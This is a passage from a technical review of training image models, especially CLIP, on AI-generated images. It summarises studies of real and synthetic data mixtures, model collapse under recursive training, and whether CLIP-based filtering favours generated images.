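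Other properties changed less. On ImageNet and on renditions of its classes, the model's confidence predicted its accuracy about as well as the real-image model's did. The model was slightly worse on average at recognising that a photograph shows none of the known classes, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.76 for the real-image model and 0.5 for guessing. Singh and colleagues got the best robustness from a mixture of real and generated images.

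### Replacing real images and adding to them

Studies of mixtures often get opposite results because some replace real images with generated ones, while others add generated images to the full real dataset. Replacement keeps the dataset the same size, so a loss in accuracy may come from having fewer real images. Addition makes the dataset larger, so a gain may come from the extra data or longer training.

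Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, mostly simulated web crawls that pick up generated images unnoticed, by replacing 20%, 40%, 80% or all of a dataset with images from Stable Diffusion. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier from random weights on ImageNet, using prompts like "A photo of African elephant" to generate the replacement images. For captioning, they fine-tuned a pretrained model, BLIP, on images of everyday scenes. CIDEr measures how closely its captions match human ones. The last column gives the linear-probe accuracy of a model trained without labels to fill in hidden parts of images.

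| Share replaced | Classifier, generated images (%) | Classifier, other web photographs (%) | Captioning (CIDEr) | Probe, learned without labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7 | 75.7 | 1.335 | 43.9 |
| 20% | 74.5 | 75.1 | 1.320 | 44.0 |
| 40% | 72.6 | 73.9 | 1.319 | 44.1 |
| 80% | 65.3 | 68.3 | 1.279 | 42.5 |
| 100% | 15.7 | 61.3 | 1.000 | 38.8 |

The classifier lost 3.1 points when 40% of the training images were generated and 10.4 at 80%, but it collapsed when no real photographs remained. Even a small share of real images evidently helps a lot to anchor the classes.

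The column for web photographs is the control. Hataya and colleagues replaced some of ImageNet's pictures with other real ones, collected by searching Google and Flickr for the class names. Replacing 40% of the pictures lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, and replacing 80% lowered it by 7.4. More than half of the loss from generated images at those shares therefore also occurs with real images from a different source, and only the rest can be due to generation.

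In image generators trained on the same mixtures, recall, a measure similar to coverage, fell from 0.644 with no generated images to 0.585 at 40% and 0.364 at 100%. FID, which combines realism and variety in one score, was best at 40%. The new generators made more typical pictures but fewer kinds of them, which improved FID until the loss of variety became too large.

In Hataya and colleagues' smaller tests, the effect of adding generated images depended on how many real images there were. With only 5% of ImageNet, the classifier reached 44.7%. Filling the other 95% with generated images raised accuracy to 52.1%, and filling it with web photographs raised it to 61.4%. With all of ImageNet present, adding generated images gave between 74.9% and 75.7% and never improved accuracy. The plain prompts may be the reason, since Yu and colleagues did gain accuracy on full ImageNet with varied ones.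 In captioning, generated images lowered the score even when real data was scarce. BLIP scored 1.290 with 5% of the real data alone and 1.220 after generated images replaced the missing 95%.

*SynthCLIP* found that adding 11.2 million generated image-caption pairs to 8.8 million real ones raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy from 33.6% to 39.1%. The mixed model trained for the same number of epochs on more than twice as many pairs, so some of the gain may come from the additional updates. Training on 20 million generated pairs alone gave 28.0%, so the mixed model's higher accuracy depended on the real pairs.

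Fan and colleagues' mixture combines the two designs by adding a second image for every caption without lengthening training, so the model trains on each real image about 16 times instead of 32. That makes the tie at 371 million captions more impressive than it looks, because half of the training steps used generated images with almost no loss in average accuracy.

The best share of generated images may be lower for a model that is already trained. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) further trained a pretrained object detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles, plus copies to which an image-editing model had added camouflage. They tested it on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, with a score out of 100 that combines naming and locating the vehicle. The detector scored 56.8 when trained on photographs alone and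 69.9 when edited images made up a quarter of the training mix, while its performance on uncamouflaged vehicles held steady. They varied the share in steps of 25%, and a quarter was consistently the best.

For one version of the editing model, Stein and colleagues report that the score fell from 67.5 to 64.9 when the share of edited images rose from 25% to 50%. The drop is about one standard deviation across their three runs, and the larger share did better on one type of camouflage. They changed the share by repeating photographs, without discarding any, so the decline reflects less training time on real pictures. The edited copies kept the original vehicle and scene, so they are much closer to photographs than DiffusionDB's images are.

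### Continued pretraining on a mixture

These results suggest that adding real pairs to DiffusionDB would have prevented most of the loss. Fan and colleagues' mixed models recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, even though only half of their training images were real. Real pairs would also let CLIP relearn ordinary objects during training, as replay does. But a mixture probably wouldn't improve the released model much. Generated images helped when real ones were scarce, and OpenAI's CLIP had already trained on 400 million real pairs, about the number at which the benefit vanished in the runs from scratch.

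The nearest published test used only generated pairs. *SynthCLIP* trained OpenAI's released ViT-B/16 further on one million of its generated pairs. Four of the five measures improved, including image retrieval, which rose from 75.6% to 78.1%, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.6% to 66.7%. Linear probe accuracy was almost unchanged, at 85.7% before and 85.8% after, so the image vectors had kept their information but matched the class names less well.

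This run lost 1.9 points, a tenth of the 18.7 lost in the DiffusionDB run, after training on half as many images. Descriptive captions, a low guidance scale and the short training probably all help to explain the difference. The paper describes the training as "a single optimization step", chosen to avoid forgetting, which may mean one pass over the million pairs or one update of the weights. The loss would be much more worrying if it came from one update.

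The same team also tested the reverse order, taking the model trained on 30 million generated pairs and continuing on the 8.8 million real ones for five epochs. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.9%, above the 33.6% of a model trained on the real pairs alone, so the model could still learn readily from real images. Nobody appears to have tried this on a released CLIP model trained further on DiffusionDB, though a few epochs on web pairs would show how much of the lost accuracy can be recovered.

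There also seems to be no direct test of a mixture. Roth and colleagues didn't separately measure the effect of the few generated images in their continued-pretraining run. A useful experiment would continue training the released model on two million real pairs, on the same two million plus two million generated ones, and on one million of each. If all three runs had the same number of updates, comparing the first two would show the effect of adding generated pairs, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of replacing real pairs with generated ones.

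Such a test would need more than one generator. The *SynthCLIP* and *StableRep* runs both used Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022. Newer generators follow captions more closely, which should reduce errors like the missing hammerhead, but classifiers trained on images from newer generators have done worse on photographs. It is unclear which effect would matter more for CLIP.

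## Repeated training on generated data, and CLIP's place in the loop

In every experiment so far, a generator made images once and another model trained on them. On the web this process can repeat, as people post generated images, web crawls collect them, and the next generator trains on the crawl. Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023) described this feedback loop in *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet* and asked whether the models would get better or worse.

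Model collapse happens when models get worse because each generation trains on the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) divides it into two stages. Early on, models lose the rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Errors arise because each generation learns from a finite sample, models can't represent the data exactly, and training methods don't find the best fit. The finite sample alone is enough to cause collapse, even in the simple case of fitting a single bell curve.

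### A Gaussian fitted to its own samples

Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a Gaussian with variance *v*<sub>0</sub> and fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the 100 numbers most probable. The fitted mean is their average, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from that average. We then discard the numbers, draw 100 more from the fitted Gaussian, and fit again.

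The fitted variance is slightly too low on average, because it measures distances from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. With *n* samples the expected shortfall is a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*, so after *t* generations

$$\mathbb{E}[v_t] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t} v_0$$

For *n* = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation and is 36.6% of the original after 100.

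The fitted mean also drifts. Its expected squared distance from the true mean equals the variance lost, which is 63.4% of *v*<sub>0</sub> after 100 generations. By then the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias, and the expected variance then stays at *v*<sub>0</sub> forever. Yet Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also proves that it does. Both facts hold because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow enormously keep the average up, while the typical run narrows. The figures below are percentages of the original variance for *n* = 100:

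| Generations | Maximum likelihood, expected | Maximum likelihood, median run | Corrected, expected | Corrected, median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4 | 82 | 100 | 91 |
| 50 | 60.5 | 37 | 100 | 60 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 13 | 100 | 36 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 0.004 | 100 | 0.6 |

The bias therefore speeds up a narrowing that would happen anyway. Consistent with this, *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) found that removing estimator bias slows the loop.

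Shumailov and colleagues also proved that, with the corrected estimate, the expected distance between the fitted Gaussian and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this growth comes from the wandering mean, not from lost variety. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that although the average distance grows, in almost every individual run it settles at a finite value, because the mean stops moving once the variance is close to zero. According to the same analysis, the variance survives only if the number of samples grows faster than linearly from one generation to the next.

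Rare cases disappear in a similar way. Suppose one picture in 100 shows a foxhound, each generation consists of 100 pictures, and each new model reproduces exactly the proportions it was given. The next generation has a 37% chance of containing no foxhounds, and if that happens, no later generation will contain one.

All of this depends on the sample size. With two million samples, as many as DiffusionDB-2M has images, the Gaussian's expected variance would shrink by 0.00005% a generation. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise show that in the foxhound model, the expected time until only one kind of picture is left is proportional to the number of samples. They calculate that at web scale, people could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. So if real generators collapse within a few generations, something other than finite samples must be the main cause.

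### How guidance speeds up the loss of variety

One possible cause is the way people sample from generators. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated training on samples biased towards typical, good-looking examples. In its Gaussian version, each generation's samples come from a distribution whose variance has been multiplied by λ. With λ = 0.9 and 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by almost 11% each generation, to 32% of its starting value after ten.

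For diffusion models, they define λ as 1/γ, where γ is the guidance scale, so DiffusionDB's sample scales of 7 and 11 correspond to λ of about 0.14 and 0.09. For images, λ only labels the setting, and the variance doesn't shrink by that factor. The strongest guidance in their main digit experiment was λ = 0.5, a scale of 2.

They trained sequences of generators on faces and on handwritten digits, with each model learning only from the previous model's output. Without a push towards typical examples, both realism and variety fell over five generations. With it, the images stayed realistic but variety fell faster. Martínez and colleagues saw the same trade-off over nine generations of diffusion models trained on handwritten digits. With their strongest guidance towards typical examples, a classifier trained on real digits still recognised nearly all the generated ones, but the digits grew much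 alike. Without guidance, some of the images no longer had the shape of any digit.

Checking only whether the images were recognisable would have missed the problem in the first of these sequences. People typically use much higher guidance scales than those in these experiments, so loops built from pictures like DiffusionDB's would presumably lose variety even faster.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

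The loops above discard the earlier data at each generation, but in practice the data already on the web remain available after a model is trained. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what changes if the old data are kept. They trained small language models on children's stories, diffusion models on the shapes of molecules, and autoencoders on photographs of faces. They compared replacing the training data with each generation's output against adding that output to all the earlier data.

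Replacing the data raised the test error in all three cases. When data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell for the stories and stayed roughly level for the molecules. For the faces it still rose, but much more slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses and accessories. Part of the benefit of accumulation came from having more data, but when Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the replaced set grow to the same size, the language models still got worse.

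Their theory for linear models explains why keeping old data helps. When data accumulate, generation *i* adds an error proportional to 1/*i*², because its samples make up a smaller share of the pool than those of earlier generations did when they were added. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so the total error is bounded. When each generation's data replace the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows steadily.

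The Gaussian behaves the same way. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved that if the first 100 real samples stay in the pool and only generated samples are added, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true variance, however many generations follow. When each generation's samples replaced the previous ones, it was down to 37% after 100 generations.

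They also analyzed batches that included fresh real data not labeled as real. Any fixed share of real data, however small, is enough for the fit to converge to the true distribution. If less than half of each new batch is generated, the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone. Above half, the decline slows sharply. At 90% generated, halving the expected squared error of the mean takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much, which is unattainable in practice. In a small test with diffusion models on CIFAR-10, every mixture with some fresh photographs improved on the first generation, though at high generated shares the improvement eventually stopped.

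*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that collapse generally persists in mixtures unless the generated share shrinks to zero. The two results rest on different assumptions. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the generated samples come from the latest fit, so they improve as the fit improves. *Strong Model Collapse* treats any data whose distribution differs from the real one as synthetic. If that difference never shrinks, a fixed share of such data will keep pulling the model away from the truth, and adding more of it won't help.

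Some of the disagreement is only about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error compared with real data, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance, loss of rare cases, and the appearance of things absent from the real data. Two teams also interpreted the same figure differently. Alemohammad and colleagues had kept a fixed set of real faces in the training data, and the generator's FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the model had got worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that collapse had been avoided. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

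The language-model experiment that made the subject famous also showed milder damage than its reputation suggests. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on text that the previous generation had written. Its error on real text rose at first and then levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues put that level at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's error. When each round kept a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

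Schaeffer and colleagues expect no runaway growth of error in models trained on web data, because real data are not deleted and datasets keep growing. They do expect rare cases to disappear, at an unknown rate. Their forecast relies on the accumulation study, which Schaeffer and a senior colleague, Koyejo, also worked on, so it isn't an independent assessment. The forecast is plausible for average error but less reassuring for a model like CLIP, whose zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet depends on telling apart more than a hundred dog breeds that each make up a tiny part of the web.

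### Clumps, textures and a cliff at 100%

The average spread of a set of images is a poor guide to what goes wrong in image generators. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a sequence of diffusion models on CIFAR-10, starting from 32,768 photographs and replacing the data each time. The early models made new pictures, but after several generations the models could only copy their training images.

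They measured this by the average distance from each generated image to the nearest training image. This distance fell almost exponentially over the generations. It followed the entropy of the training set closely (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale) and its variance much less closely.

Shi and colleagues estimate entropy from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour, which can shrink even when variance stays about the same. For example, the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 have a variance of 5, and each is 2 away from its nearest neighbour. The numbers 0.7, 0.8, 5.2 and 5.3 have a variance of about 5.1, but each is only 0.1 from its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that generated images drift towards the second pattern, with many tight clumps spread over about the same range. A model trained on such clumps can easily memorise them.

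Their remedy is to pick training images that lie far from the ones already picked, using distances between DINOv2 vectors. When each generation trained on a fixed-size subset of all the images so far, real and generated, this lowered FID at the eighth generation from 75.7 to 44.7. On faces, 65% of the images the procedure chose in the eighth generation were real photographs, where random choice would have given 12.5%. The procedure had no information about which images were real, but it favored the photographs because they lay further from the other images.

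How quickly a loop fails seems to depend on how varied the original pictures are. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) treat the sequence of generations as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. They say the loop settles into a small, fixed set of patterns, which they call neural resonance, when the chain is ergodic (it ends up in the same place wherever it starts) and the images' vectors shrink onto fewer and fewer directions. The name comes from a 1969 sound piece by Alvin Lucier, who repeatedly played and re-recorded his voice in a room until only the room's resonant tones were left.

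A class-guided diffusion model retrained on its own handwritten digits still produced recognisable digits, but they became repetitive. With photographs from five ImageNet classes, the generated images lost most of their recognisable objects within five generations of retraining and ended as textures or blobs of colour.

The account describes these outcomes better than it predicts them. Vats and colleagues classify the digit model trained without class labels as ergodic, but its output was still changing after 100 generations, so that chain's final state is an assumption. Every retrained model in these tests also learned only from its predecessor's output, which was the worst case in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' comparison.

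A larger experiment suggests how far mixing real and generated images protects a generator, at least for one generation. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (*MONET*, 2026) built an open collection of 103.8 million image-text pairs for training text-to-image models. To decide how many generated images the collection could safely include, they trained six diffusion models on mixtures of ImageNet photographs, with new machine-written captions, and images from the generator FLUX.2-klein. The diversity score measures how different ten images from the same prompt look.

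| Share of training images generated | FID (lower is better) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 0.47 |

The models in the table showed no harm unless their training data contained no photographs. Hataya and colleagues' ImageNet classifier also did far worse with no photographs than when 20% of its training images were photographs, although its accuracy had been falling well before that point. Nobody trained a second generation on the output of these six models, so the table can't show whether the 75% mixture would still be harmless after ten rounds.

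### A captioner and a generator in one loop

CLIP links images with text, so the training loops most similar to one involving CLIP are those that use both kinds of data. In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) ran ten generations of fine-tuning with Stable Diffusion and the captioning model BLIP-2. They started from 1,000 captioned photographs from MSCOCO and measured variety as the variance of the output's CLIP vectors.

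The variety of Stable Diffusion's images fell about four times as fast when it trained on its own images as when it trained on the photographs. Objects and background details that the captions didn't mention disappeared. Colours became more saturated, and women made up a larger share of the people shown in various occupations. Turning the saturation down after each generation reversed most of that shift towards women.

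When BLIP-2 was trained on its own captions, their variety rose. After ten generations, it used about 200 more distinct tokens on the test images than a copy trained on human captions, but its grammar had deteriorated. Hu and colleagues think the variety rose because pictures contain more variation than the sentences describing them. Collapse can't be defined as shrinking variety if one half of an image-text system can get worse while its variety grows.

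They then connected the two models. In one arrangement, one model generated each new batch and a frozen copy of the other relabelled it, so BLIP-2 wrote new captions for Stable Diffusion's images, or Stable Diffusion drew new images for BLIP-2's captions. In the second arrangement, both models kept training on the shared output. BLEU-4 measures how many four-word sequences a caption shares with human-written captions.

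| Arrangement | Generator's FID after ten generations (lower is better) | Captioner's BLEU-4 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| Frozen partner relabels | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models keep training | 312.5 | 0.009 |

Results improved when the partner model was frozen and worsened when it kept changing, presumably because two models that adapt to each other have no fixed reference point. Mixing in images from another frozen generator, FLUX.1, helped the most, with an FID of 194.2. All these scores are very poor in absolute terms, as one would expect after full fine-tuning on 1,000 generated pairs at a time, so the ranking is more informative than the scores themselves.

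As Stable Diffusion's images lost variety, their CLIP similarity to the captions rose. A picture that shows only what its caption mentions matches the caption better, but it is less representative of what the world looks like.

### Why the DiffusionDB run is one step

In Balestriero and colleagues' experiment, CLIP trained on images that Stable Diffusion had made, and nobody used the changed CLIP to make or choose new images. The eight epochs were passes over the same two million images, so they don't count as generations. In the Gaussian example, this would be like studying the same 100 numbers eight times.

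CLIP produces no images, so it can't train on its own output and could collapse only in a loop with a generator. The 18.7-point drop came in the first epoch, before errors could have built up over generations of models. Shumailov and colleagues discuss forgetting as related to model collapse but not a full explanation of it. A model can forget in a single round of training on real photographs of something else, whereas collapse requires one model's errors to become the next model's training data.

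The collapse research still helps somewhat in interpreting the run. DiffusionDB contributed only generated images, and training on only generated images did the most harm in nearly every loop above and in Aubin and colleagues' mixtures.

### The loop CLIP could belong to

CLIP has two jobs in the making of image generators. People use it to clean web data, by discarding images whose similarity to their captions falls below a threshold, and some generators read their prompts through its text encoder. If generated images then return to the web and someone trains a new CLIP-style model on them, the loop is complete. The links are not equally well documented:

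| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| CLIP scores filter web datasets | Documented. LAION's makers used such a threshold, and Aubin and colleagues describe it as an early standard method. |
| Generators train on those datasets | Documented. Stable Diffusion trained on LAION data. |
| Generators read prompts through CLIP | Documented for the first version of Stable Diffusion. Aubin and colleagues' generator uses a language model, Qwen3-4B, instead. |
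| Generated images enter web datasets | Documented by examples in LAION-5B, without a count. |
| New CLIP-style models train on those datasets | Documented. Roth and colleagues started from a model trained on LAION-2B. |
| CLIP's scores favour generated images | Indirect evidence only. |

The weights of OpenAI's own CLIP have not changed since 2021, so the data that passes through its filter or text encoder can't degrade it. In this respect, it is closer to the frozen partner in Hu and colleagues' experiment than to the one that kept training. CLIP becomes part of the loop only when someone trains a new CLIP model on a recent crawl and then uses it to filter the next crawl or guide the next generator.

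A frozen filter can still do damage because it applies the same biases every time. It would probably keep a larger share of Marwood and colleagues' generated "nails", which actually show screws and bolts, than of the photographs of nails. The next generator and a new CLIP trained on the same crawl would then both learn that nails have threads. No one has followed a mistake like this through the full loop.

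Newer practice reduces CLIP's role in parts of the loop. Aubin and colleagues replaced the web captions with descriptions from several image-captioning models instead of discarding pairs with low CLIP scores. They found that standard CLIP scores matched human judgments poorly on long captions, because the model cuts text off at 77 tokens, and switched to a version that accepts longer text. Their dataset still includes CLIP ViT-B/32 vectors for every image, and they used zero-shot classification to estimate what the images show. CLIP's errors can therefore still influence how people balance the data.

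### How many web images are generated, and whether CLIP prefers them

Alemohammad and colleagues show that LAION-5B contains images from at least four generators: AICAN, Pix2Pix, StyleGAN and DALL-E. All four are older than Stable Diffusion, so the dataset largely predates the surge in generated images after August 2022, and a crawl made today should contain many more of them. They also predict that generated data will soon outnumber real data on the web, but none of these studies measures the share of web images that are generated. Schaeffer and colleagues think the share of real data is clearly falling, but are unsure whether it will approach zero.

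A count of AI-generated images would be hard to trust, because it needs a detector that works on images from every generator. Willi and colleagues' CLIP-based detectors did much worse on image collections they hadn't been trained on, so a count made with them could be far too high or far too low.

Aubin and colleagues added about 13.8 million labelled images from three named generators to MONET, or 13% of its 103.8 million images. The rest come mostly from the web collections LAION and COYO, and no filtering step tests whether a web image is generated, so the total share of generated images is unknown. Several steps probably favour generated images by accident. Images from LAION and COYO had to be at least 512 pixels on each side and score 5 or more for visual appeal, and only about 91 million of 2.8 billion met both requirements. Generators routinely produce large, tidy images. The same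 rules exclude the small, blurred photographs that Fan and colleagues' CLIP, trained only on generated images, struggled with.

Some evidence suggests that CLIP scores favour generated images, but it is not conclusive. In zero-shot classification, CLIP was right more often on Marwood and colleagues' generated images than on photographs, and it gave high scores to some of Geng and colleagues' malformed "flutes". In Hu and colleagues' loop, CLIP similarity rose as the images grew less varied. This may be partly because the first version of Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder to process prompts, so its images are aligned from the start with how CLIP represents the words. A search engine that ranks images by CLIP similarity would have the same bias.

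Those comparisons used class names and short captions. Web captions are messier, and a generated image posted with an unrelated title would gain no advantage. The direct test would be to mix known numbers of photographs and generated images, each with its original online caption, apply a standard CLIP threshold, and count how many of each remain. Shi and colleagues' selection method would be a useful comparison, because on faces it kept five times as many photographs as random selection would.
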